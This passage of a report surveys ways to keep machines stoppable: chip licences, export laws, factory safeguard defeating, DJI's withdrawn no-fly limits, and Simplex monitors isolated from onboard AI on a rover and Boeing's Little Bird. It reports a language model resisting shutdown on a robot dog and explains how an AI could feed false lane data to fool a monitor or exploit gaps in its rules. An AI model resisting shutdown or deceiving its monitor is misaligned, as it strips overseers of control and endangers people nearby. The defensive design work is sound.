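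The owner's physical access is a harder problem. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected owners against outsiders, whereas here the owner may be the attacker. Petrie concedes that the firmware version can't withstand physical attacks, and argues that they need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable for a data centre, which is useless to a smuggler unless most of its chips work. It is much weaker for a drone, because misusing one may require unlocking only one chip. The thousands of circuits in the 2025 design would make even a single chip hard to unlock, but nobody has yet built that design into a robot's computer.

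Stealing the regulator's private key would be worse than breaking into any one chip, because the thief could sign unlimited licences. Petrie recommends requiring several independent signatures, keeping keys in specialised secure hardware, and using a different key for each batch of chips so that one theft doesn't unlock them all. The 2025 design wires the public key permanently into the circuit so that an owner can't substitute another, but presumably the regulator can't replace it either if someone steals the matching private key.

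If an attacker or a fire destroyed every copy of the private key, nobody could renew the licences, and all the chips that depended on it would stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. A broken connection could also stop chips whose users have done nothing wrong, so the 2025 design allows licences to last for days, with satellite links or couriers as possible emergency routes for renewing them.

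### Whose hand is on the switch

Wrongful shutdown can also be deliberate. A government that issues licences for chips in other countries could let them lapse during a trade dispute, and a hospital or an army abroad would be unwise to depend on machines that a foreign official can stop by declining to renew a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that states could see binding rules in chips as a violation of their sovereignty, and that whoever sets such rules gains a great deal of power with little effort. It suggests requiring signatures from several states, or accepting a licence from any one of several. The second option would prevent any single state from shutting down another's chips, but it would also let a friendly state keep a dangerous machine running.

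In August 2025 David Reber, chief security officer of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so, since Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible backdoors in chips it sold in China.

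The security argument still has some force. One of Petrie's goals for the 2025 design is to prevent anyone from using the security circuits to block legitimate users. Supporters can reply that an expiring licence isn't a backdoor, since the buyer knows about it and it lapses without anyone breaking into the chip. But a licence required for all use of a chip is in effect a kill switch, and buyers would have to trust whoever holds the key.

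### US legislation in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for security features in exported AI chips, is about tracking chips, not stopping them. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or even periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that inspections announced in advance would give smugglers time to hide the evidence.

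A location check of this kind doesn't need an off-switch. In its strictest form, however, it would require the chip to respond to signals over a network, which an offline robot can't do.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. A company that can track its chips could also still refuse to build kill switches into them.

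By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add three chip measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip export bills. The centrepiece is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip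 Security Act was one of three bills under consideration in November and is presumably among those attached, but Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December.

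## Interlocks and limits that operators switch off

The people who run a machine are usually the ones best placed to disable its stop. The best evidence on how often they do it comes from German factories, where accident insurers have surveyed safety specialists twice. DJI, the largest consumer drone manufacturer, limited where its drones could fly, then withdrew that limit itself in Europe and the United States.

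### Two German surveys of factory machines

Defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective so that a machine can run in a way its designer didn't intend. In a 2004 survey published in 2006, the German accident insurers now grouped in DGUV asked people who worked in or inspected metalworking companies how common this was. They received 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents thought that just under 37% of protective devices were defeated, either permanently or for particular jobs. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third.

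The insurers' research institute ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022, which DGUV describes in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The table compares the survey's results with figures from *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), which separates permanent from temporary cases.

| | Published in 2006 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940, metalworking | 839, all sectors |
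| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |

The problem seems to have shrunk, and 57% of respondents to the later survey believed it had over the previous ten years. But the surveys measured different things in different industries. In wood and metal companies alone, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. That doesn't rule out an improvement, because the later survey counted a machine even if only one of its devices was defeated. Both surveys also rest on estimates, and the later one recruited people partly through social media, which may have attracted people already worried about the subject.

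Time was the main reason people gave in the first survey. Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43% of the answers, and convenience was also common. Inspectors then filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device or staff pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. These cases can't be used to estimate how common tampering is, but they give more detail about who does it and why. Most of the machines were fairly modern. Inspectors rated the added danger at 4.23 on a six-point scale, while operators rated it at 2.53. DGUV explains that people who work this way every day without being hurt come to think it is safe. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the machines, though the missing safeguard did not cause all of them.

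The employer tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of the 202 cases, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown that it was possible. In the later survey, half the respondents knew of a case of tampering that a manager had also known about. Respondents at workplaces where managers tolerated tampering estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were twice as likely to report an accident caused by it. Tolerance probably encourages tampering, but the correlation could partly arise because managers are more likely to know about tampering when it is widespread.

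EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate that bypassed safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a bulletin after people died on skid-steer loaders (small earthmoving vehicles) with bypassed safety devices.

### A milling machine and its door

A computer-controlled milling machine cuts metal parts behind a sliding door, and an interlock stops the cutter when the door opens. The interlock barely interferes with normal production, because the operator has no reason to open the door until the part is finished.

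When setting up the machine for a new part, the operator needs to see whether the tool meets the metal at the programmed position, and coolant may cover the window. With a simple interlock, each check means stopping the machine, opening the door, looking, closing the door and starting again. If that takes 40 seconds and a set-up needs 30 checks, the interlock adds 20 minutes to every set-up, or an hour a day in a workshop that makes three different parts each day. The danger also feels small because the operator is standing there watching carefully.

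A small study for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that operators of computer-controlled machine tools commonly defeated interlocks when setting up, trying out a new program, clearing metal chips or removing rough edges, and that both managers and operators regarded this as normal. In the later German survey, the tasks respondents named most often were finding and clearing faults (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%).

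Operators sometimes disable a safeguard because they have no other way to do the job. DGUV found that about 30 to 40% of the machines that operators had tampered with for automatic running or setting up offered no safe method for the task. In 69% of cases where someone had disabled a safeguard for one particular task, nobody restored it for automatic production. An operator who wanted a better view of a slow adjustment can therefore end up beside an unguarded cutter running at full speed. About 5% of operators didn't know that their machine had been altered.

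### How ISO 14119 deals with the motive

Standards had long required that interlocks not be easy to defeat. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, designers should also work out why someone would want to defeat them, and the 2013 edition includes a method for this. For each operating mode, the designer checks whether people can do their tasks with the safeguard in place, and whether the work would be quicker, easier or more visible without it. If defeating the safeguard would give an advantage, the designer should first try to remove that advantage, then make defeat harder to the extent that a motive remains. Pilz, a manufacturer of safety devices, notes that the standard covers set-up and other special modes as well as automatic running.

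The usual remedy on a milling machine is a set-up mode, which lets the machine run with the door open, but only slowly and only while the operator holds down a dead man's control. The operator can then see the work without losing time. If the permitted speed is too slow to be useful, operators again have a reason to bypass the interlock.

The German institute has built similar thinking into design examples, training and an app that helps designers identify incentives, according to DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015). The later survey offers some indirect evidence that motive matters. In it, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors, but only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers getting in the way less. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat,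 and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

The operator of a robot that runs an onboard model would have the same kind of motive to disable its scanner if the scanner stopped the robot for every drifting plastic bag. Reducing false stops therefore helps prevent tampering, as long as the designer doesn't do so by making the scanner miss people.

### What DJI's no-fly limits did

In 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for small drones, DJI introduced limits on where its drones could fly. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas (Fortune, 2015), warned the pilot through an app, and would not fly into those areas. The drone's own position triggered the limit, so nobody had to send a stop command.

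DJI expanded its map of no-fly zones after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. According to Kedmey (2015), the company announced an update that would disable flights within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports.

Pilots with permission to fly in a restricted area could ask DJI to unlock it. In the United States, a pilot could get FAA permission almost instantly through an automated service, but often still had to wait for somebody at DJI to review the unlock request.

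DJI began replacing the limits with warnings in January 2024 in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI (2025) announced that the remaining EU countries would follow in January 2025. The US change took effect on 13 January 2025. Once a pilot installed the update, the former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA maps. The app still showed an alert but no longer stopped the drone from entering.

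Factory users remove safeguards one machine at a time, but DJI removed this limit from most of its consumer and professional drones with an official update. A company that can add a limit to every machine it has sold can generally remove it the same way. DJI had adopted this one voluntarily, so it had no legal duty to keep it.

### DJI's reasons and the reply

DJI argued that aviation law makes the operator responsible for a flight, and that in more than a decade regulators had not required such limits. They had preferred training, automated flight approvals and Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies each drone in flight. DJI's old airport zones also didn't always match the FAA's.

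Its head of global policy, Adam Welsh, compared the drones to a Cessna, which doesn't prevent its pilot from entering restricted airspace. DroneXL (2025) also quotes him as saying of the limits, "It was never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong". He is probably right, but most pilots who wander into an airport's airspace do so because they don't know the rules or weren't paying attention, and a drone that stops at the boundary is effective at keeping them out.

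Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, made much the same objection. He wrote that there was substantial evidence that automatic limits had contributed to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who know little about airspace. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) adds that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, so the lightest models can now fly with neither the automatic limit nor its supposed replacement. Commercial UAV News warned that airports and other sensitive sites shouldn't rely on Remote ID alone, because some of the technology is limited and many older drones probably don't comply. Remote ID also only helps people find a drone or its pilot, and doesn't stop the drone from flying.

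Critics also pointed to a small DJI drone that damaged a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles a few days before the change. The incident is weak evidence for either side. The old limits were still in force in the US at the time, and Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, notes that the aircraft seems to have stayed outside the area closed to other traffic, so a no-fly zone might have made no difference. Some people suspected that DJI was retaliating against a possible US ban, because the announcement came ten days after a government notice that could lead to one. DJI denied this and said it had planned the change months earlier. It also said the European change had brought no sign of increased risk, but gave no figures.

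The change matters more for a drone flown by an onboard model out of contact than for one flown by a pilot with a screen, because an alert works only if someone reads it. The old limit would have turned the drone back no matter who or what was steering, provided its GPS position was right.

### The position in late 2026

Removing a drone's limits can be a crime in China. In June 2026 a Shenzhen court sentenced a man to eight months in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan for altering drones' control systems and selling them, according to a police notice in 新华网's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026). The court also ordered him to give up the more than 20,000 yuan he had made. Several of the drones had flown illegally high. 网易's *盗版大疆APP宣称可关闭GPS、解除120米限高* (2026) reports that in October DJI warned customers against a pirated app advertised as removing limits, so there is evidently still demand for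 such tools despite the prosecutions.

*The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) describes an August proposal by the US Federal Communications Commission to ban DJI models with laser scanners, thermal cameras or aerosol systems. Such a ban would not restore the no-fly limits.

### Secure boot, signed firmware and seals

A maker that wants its limits to last can make the software hard to replace. With signed firmware, the machine installs an update only if the update carries a signature made with the maker's private key. Secure boot makes a similar check each time the machine starts. A small program permanently built into the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on until the whole system is running. If someone has altered any of these programs, the machine does not start or loads an approved version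 instead.

These checks also offer some protection against an onboard model that rewrites the stop's software, because the altered version should fail the check at the next start. They offer less protection before then, and they may not cover ordinary settings, such as a lost-link rule that the owner is allowed to change. A signature also shows only who approved the software. DJI's withdrawal of its no-fly limits would have passed any such check, because it came from DJI.

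A tamper-evident seal is a sticker, wire or coating that breaks visibly when someone opens a device's case. It doesn't prevent them from opening it, so its value depends on someone checking the seal later and being able to penalize tampering. Seals therefore suit a rented robot that goes back to its owner every month better than a drone that its buyer never returns, because nobody may ever check the drone's seal.

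An owner with physical possession and unlimited time is the hardest person to stop from switching off a machine's limits. A thief or remote attacker may have minutes before someone notices, while an owner can try for months without setting off an alarm, buy a second machine to practise on, and replace parts that block the change. The maker had to finish the hardware before selling it. If one owner succeeds with software, others may be able to copy the result easily, as the trade in altered drones suggests.

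Secure boot is still worth having because it defeats casual tampering, which is probably the most common kind. In about three quarters of the German factory cases, the tampering had taken little effort. Deterring a determined owner requires something outside the machine, such as an inspection, an insurer or a court.

### Owners with good reasons

Locks also hinder people with legitimate reasons to open a machine. If the maker has gone out of business and the software accepts only parts the maker approved, an owner who needs to replace a worn sensor may have to scrap the machine or, worse, may keep using it with a faulty stop. Independent researchers also need access, because buyers otherwise have to rely on the maker's claim that a stop works.

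Emergency use was one of DJI's strongest arguments against the limits. Its public safety director, Wayne Baker, described the search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to go through permissions. DJI had no documented case in which an unlocking delay led to a death. It cited more than 1,000 drone rescues since 2013, but most of that period was under the old limits, so the figure is evidence that drones are useful in rescues but little evidence of how much harm the limits did. Agencies could also prepare by asking DJI to unlock every drone they owned, using a template letter in *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide for US emergency services.

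Advance approval for trained crews therefore seems a better answer to emergencies than removing the limit for everyone. The approval could expire unless renewed, and the drone could record each use. Like the milling machine's set-up mode, this would give people a safe way to do necessary work without defeating the safeguard. DJI would still have had to pay staff to review requests around the clock, and roof inspectors would still have had to ask twice. About half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so asking twice was a real burden on ordinary work.

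To allow repair and research, a maker could lock only the stop and its settings, leaving the owner free to change the AI model, the cameras or the battery. But even this narrower lock would prevent owners from fixing a badly designed stop. The builders of OpenPodcar2 made their vehicle safer by replacing the mobility scooter's original motor controller, which could have driven it fast in reverse if a signal was lost. They could not have made this change if the scooter had accepted only its maker's controller.

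## Isolating the stop from the AI on a rover and a helicopter

An onboard model, or malware that has taken over the machine's computer, may be able to end the program that is meant to stop the machine. Unlike an owner who wants to disable the stop, this software doesn't have to get in from outside. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model running a robot dog interfered with a software shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

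OpenPodcar2's hand-held trigger avoids this problem, but a robot that works alone has nobody to hold the trigger. If deciding when to stop requires more than a timeout or a boundary check, the robot usually needs more software, and engineers have to isolate that software from the AI.

### A simple controller behind a complicated one

The usual starting point is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others proposed in the 1990s for trying out new control software on machines where a failure would be dangerous. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control of the motors between them.

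*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a slow program that provably sorts any list correctly, and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The computer can run the fast one and check whether its output is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the computer uses the slow program instead. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, so it can't pass the check by returning a different list. The final result is therefore correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

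The monitor on a moving machine often can't tell whether a command is correct, but it only needs to work out whether the fallback controller could still recover after the machine carried out the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated control software and a second controller based on the one from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The newer software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older design can handle.

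Sha sets three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complicated software must not corrupt the monitor or the fallback controller, these simpler parts must run on time, and they must keep working despite every fault the designers planned for. A robot whose AI can shut down the monitor program fails the first condition, even if the monitor's code is perfect.

### Two domains on one chip

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built in Pisa and designed to meet these conditions on a single chip. It uses a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides the hardware between operating systems. The AI runs in one domain under ordinary Linux, which the designers treat as untrustworthy. The monitor and the fallback controller run in a separate, safe domain. Each domain has its own processor cores and memory.

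The safe domain also controls the motors and the sensors that the monitor needs. The AI has no direct connection to the motors. It reads measurements that the safe domain passes to it, computes a command and writes it to shared memory. The safe domain then accepts or rejects it. If the AI's domain crashed, or malware ended every program in it, the monitor would still run and control the motors.

Two separate computers would also isolate the stop from the AI, and many robots are built that way. Nesti and colleagues chose one chip because small machines have tight limits on space, weight and power.

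They tried the design on a laboratory pendulum and on a wheeled rover.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system in the safe domain | A small real-time system | Linux, cut down and without internet access |
| What the monitor reads | Two angles and how fast each is changing | Distances ahead and 45 degrees to either side |
| How often the monitor runs | Every 2 milliseconds | Every 100 milliseconds |
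| What the fallback controller does | Balances the pole | Limits the speed, then stops the rover |
| When the AI regains control | When the pole is well balanced again | After a stop, when a person confirms it |

### Keeping a pole upright

The pendulum has a motor that swings a horizontal arm, with a pole hinged at the arm's end. The controller has to move the arm to keep the pole upright. The AI was a tiny neural network with 769 adjustable numbers, and the fallback controller used a standard formula to push back in proportion to the error.

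The monitor combines the two angles and their rates of change into a single instability index, xᵀPx, where x is the list of the four measurements and P is a table of weights. The designers chose the weights so that the fallback controller should be able to rescue the pole from any state with an index below 1. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers might swap back and forth many times a second. The monitor also checks that the AI's commands are recent.

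When someone gave the pole a hard push, the neural network drove it towards falling. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole before the network took over again. Over 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip from the safe domain to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle. A larger model could easily miss that deadline, but the monitor would then use the fallback controller, so a slow AI would reduce performance but not safety.

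Nesti and colleagues point out a gap in this scheme. The monitor checks the pole's present state, not the state the next command will produce, so one very bad command could in principle carry the pole past the point of recovery between checks. They left out a prediction of the next state because computing time was limited and their boundary was cautious, and they never saw this failure in their tests. They also tested points along the boundary in simulation, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and found none from which the fallback controller failed, though they accept that this isn't a guarantee.

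### The rover in the corridor

The rover drove itself along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide, with one right turn and one left turn. A laser scanner measured distances, and a camera looked for a printed code that marked the end of the course. The camera belonged to the AI's domain. The safe domain used only the laser scanner, because its measurements are more dependable than distances estimated from pictures.

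The monitor divides the space near obstacles into three zones. The safe domain limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the AI can drive again.

In one test, the AI's side constantly commanded a speed close to the rover's maximum of about 3 metres per second while the rover faced a wall. The zones slowed and stopped the rover before it hit the wall. In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

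Nesti and colleagues also imitated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The network had never driven that fast, and the rover weaved from side to side. The safe domain slowed the rover when it neared the walls. The rover reached the end of the corridor, and the monitor never triggered a stop.

This is useful evidence that the speed limits work when the AI's commands are bad, but it is weak evidence about whether an attacker could reach the monitor. Nesti and colleagues note that doubling the speed might not count as a proper cyberattack, and nobody tried to break through the hypervisor. The rover's sides were also less well protected than its front. The designers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a narrow corridor. They considered this safe partly because the network's speed commands were limited to 1 metre per second.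 The simulated attack removed that limit, so the rover's safety at the sides depended partly on correct commands from the controller that the monitor was meant to guard against.

### How much room the rover needs

Like a drone's inner boundary, the rover's zones have to leave room to brake. A vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a has

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a.

Nesti and colleagues set their zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. For example, if the delay is 0.2 seconds (two monitor cycles) and the rover brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared, it would need 1.425 metres to stop from the outer zone's limit of 1.5 metres per second. It would travel 0.3 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking.

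The rover needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 5.1 metres from its top speed of 3 metres per second. If the monitor didn't slow the rover before stopping it, the stop zone would have to allow for the top speed everywhere, and the rover could hardly move in a two-metre corridor. Slowing the rover in stages allows a short stop zone.

The stopping distance depends on the floor. If a wet patch halves the braking deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the rover needs 2.55 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. A monitor still set for 1.425 metres would trigger the stop too late, even though its software was working correctly and the AI had not interfered with it.

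### The attack on Boeing's Little Bird

The best evidence that isolation can withstand a determined attacker comes from Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it as a test aircraft in a programme to protect military vehicles from cyberattack. Its flight computer reads the sensors and flies the aircraft, while its mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles equipment such as the camera.

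In 2013 a professional test team broke into the original version. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have a machine-checked mathematical proof that it does what its specification says. Further proofs show that, in a correctly configured system, no program can gain more access than the designers gave it or change data without permission.

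The engineers confined the camera's software to its own compartment. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the test team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt system and failed. DARPA then let them into the camera's compartment with full administrator rights there and all the code and documentation. They could crash the compartment, according to the seL4 project, but they could not get out of it. DARPA repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board, and the attack did not affect the helicopter's safe operation. The pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

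The attackers had nearly every advantage except unlimited time, so this is much stronger evidence than the Pisa test. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists the kernel's start-up and timing channels among the things the proofs left out, and notes that the proofs used a simplified model of the memory hardware. A timing channel leaks information through how long an operation takes. It might expose a secret key, but it wouldn't directly let the camera's software switch anything off.

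It's harder to say how far the result applies to a machine flown by an onboard model. The engineers could keep the camera's software from affecting the flight because it didn't need to steer, but a model that flies the aircraft does. Isolation can stop that model from tampering with the monitor, but the monitor still has to check the model's commands.

### When the AI and the monitor share hardware

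The hypervisor on the Pisa rover separated the two domains, but both still depended on one chip and one circuit board. If the board loses power, the AI, the monitor and the fallback controller all stop. The motor drives then need their own watchdog, or the rover could continue at its last commanded speed. A flaw in the hypervisor could also expose both domains. EASA's simple method for civil drones is stricter because it lets the termination system share only the power supply with the flight controls.

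The rover's safe domain ran Linux, a further weakness that the pendulum's doesn't share. The designers chose Linux because it already had drivers for the laser scanner and the motors. Even a cut-down Linux contains far more code than a small real-time system, so there are more places for a fault. The designers also reported that the robot software running on top of Linux occasionally behaved unexpectedly.

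Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, warned that a Simplex design built only in software remains exposed to faults in the operating system and the processor. They moved part of the design into dedicated circuits. In tests on a pendulum, this design kept working when they introduced faults in the control software and in the operating system. Dedicated circuits cost more and are harder to change later, though that difficulty is partly an advantage for a stop that the AI must not alter.

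The separation also has to survive a restart, so secure boot should cover the hypervisor and its settings as well as the monitor.

### When the monitor is wrong

An experiment with a delivery robot shows how a careful analysis can still miss something. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot on a two-metre-wide pavement to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. They trained a neural network to steer it, and made a deliberately bad version by cutting the training short. The fallback controller steered towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path, at no more than half a metre per second.

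To decide when the fallback controller should take over, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths, nearly 1.2 million runs in all. Within the region where the controller reliably recovered, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot could move 0.05 metres in one control cycle, so they set the switch to happen at 0.631 metres from the path. The fallback controller then kept control for 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle the robot.

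They then ran the whole system in a more detailed simulation, on a course with right-angled turns. With the badly trained network alone, the robot strayed up to 2.753 metres. Adding the monitor and the fallback controller reduced this to 0.936 metres, which met the 1-metre requirement with only about 6 centimetres to spare and was well above the 0.681 metres the analysis had predicted. Even with the properly trained network, the robot strayed up to 0.708 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute the error to the sharp turns, which their random paths had not covered.

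Nothing had attacked the monitor, and it switched when its rule required. But the rule was based on a set of paths that left out street corners, which are common on a delivery robot's routes. An AI trying to cause harm could look for such gaps, and a test with random faults would be unlikely to find them first.

### Letting the monitor use the AI's output

A monitor that ignores the AI's output is harder to deceive but has less information about its surroundings. On a road, it may detect an obstacle but not which lane the obstacle is in, so it brakes for cars parked harmlessly to one side. Needless stops give people a reason to switch the monitor off, much as the factory operators bypass guards.

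*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor of a driverless car use some of the AI's output. The monitor detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a method whose limits are known. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the equipment. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the monitor would detect anything 30 centimetres tall within 10 metres, and the car would have to drive slowly enough to stop in that distance. With a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, its top speed would be about 28 km/h.

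The monitor also takes the position of the lane markings from the AI, which is new. If an obstacle is in the car's own lane, the monitor brakes. If it is in the next lane, the monitor only releases the throttle. Bansal and colleagues argue that the monitor can use the AI's lane detection because it doesn't feed into the AI's obstacle detection, the function that the monitor checks. They rule out using any output that does, because one fault could then cause errors in both the AI and the monitor.

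In a driving simulator test of the design, the AI was made to miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the AI alone, while the older monitor and the new one both stopped it every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished one of ten runs with the older monitor and seven of ten with the new one, again without a collision. In a separate simulator, the monitor alerted the AI to the obstacle and let it try to plan another route before braking. The car finished 29 of 39 runs.

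These are good results for an AI that makes honest mistakes, but the tests assumed working sensors and obstacles that don't move. The picture changes if the AI gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error causes a crash by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does when nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the monitor. Bansal and colleagues derive the chance of a crash in each case:

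| Design | Chance of a crash | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.91 |
| Monitor that ignores the AI | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Monitor that uses the AI's lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.26 |

The values in the last column are only illustrative. For accidental errors, f₃ may well be small. But if a model, or malware controlling it, chose its false lane markings to hide an obstacle from the monitor, f₃ would be close to 1. The third formula would then be almost the same as the first, and the monitor would give almost no protection. Bansal and colleagues did not set out to handle deliberate deception, and a designer who worries about it should be reluctant to let the monitor depend on the AI for anything.

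### Harm that breaks no rule

Even a perfect, tamper-proof monitor enforces only the limits its designers set. When the Pisa rover ran at double speed, its controller was clearly not doing what its makers intended, yet the rover finished the course without a safety stop. This was correct under the rules, because the safe domain kept its speed down near the walls. But a robot could also park across a fire exit, follow someone home or deliver medicine to the wrong patient while keeping a safe distance from every obstacle.

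Some of this could go into the rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes putting a Simplex layer around large AI models in vehicles and drones. The AI would turn its camera images into an explicit description of objects and their relationships, which other software could check against written requirements. A monitor could use such a description to keep a robot out of doorways, which it can't do with only three laser distances. However, the description comes from an AI, so it can be mistaken or, in the worst case, deliberately false, and someone still has to think of cases like the fire exit beforehand.

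When the robot does something that no rule covers, a person has to notice and order a stop, and the order has to reach the monitor without passing through the AI. On Little Bird, the link to the ground station ran through trusted software outside the camera's compartment. On the Pisa rover, the wireless connection belonged to the AI's domain, so a stop command sent that way would have depended on the software it was meant to stop. Giving the safe domain its own small receiver would fix this while the robot stayed in radio range.

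## Emergency stops for humanoid robots

The Pisa rover's fallback controller only had to stop the rover, which then stayed where it was. A two-legged robot's motors have to make constant small corrections to keep it standing still, so it falls if someone cuts power to the motors.

Cutting the power works well for a factory arm because the floor holds the arm up. *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*, part of a manual from the arm maker Doosan Robotics, describes a stop that cuts power to every joint at once and engages brakes at the same moment, since the joints would otherwise keep turning under their own momentum. A humanoid stopped this way in mid-stride would topple, because with its joints locked it couldn't move to keep its balance.

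A falling robot can hurt someone, and people often press an emergency stop because somebody is close to the robot. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, nearly four times the energy at which a blunt falling object can kill, although the floor would absorb much of it.

A walking robot can't freeze with the power on either, because its momentum carries it over the foot it is standing on. In the simplest model of walking, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h has to place its next foot about v × √(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.7 metres, that distance is 27 centimetres. At 2 metres per second, it is 53 centimetres. A small robot may not be able to step that far and would then need several steps to stop.

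Developers therefore have to teach a legged robot to stop. Taylor (2026), in *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now*, describes a humanoid that beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record by two tenths of a second at a competition in China. Nobody had programmed it to stop, so it ran into a cushioned wall at full speed and fell.

### The fail-passive gap

Safety standards for machinery generally assume that a machine is safe once its power is off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a 2026 feasibility study by four Siemens engineers, calls this the fail-passive assumption. The study calls the resulting problem with humanoids the fail-passive gap. A humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand, which it can hold only while its motors, sensors and balancing software keep working.

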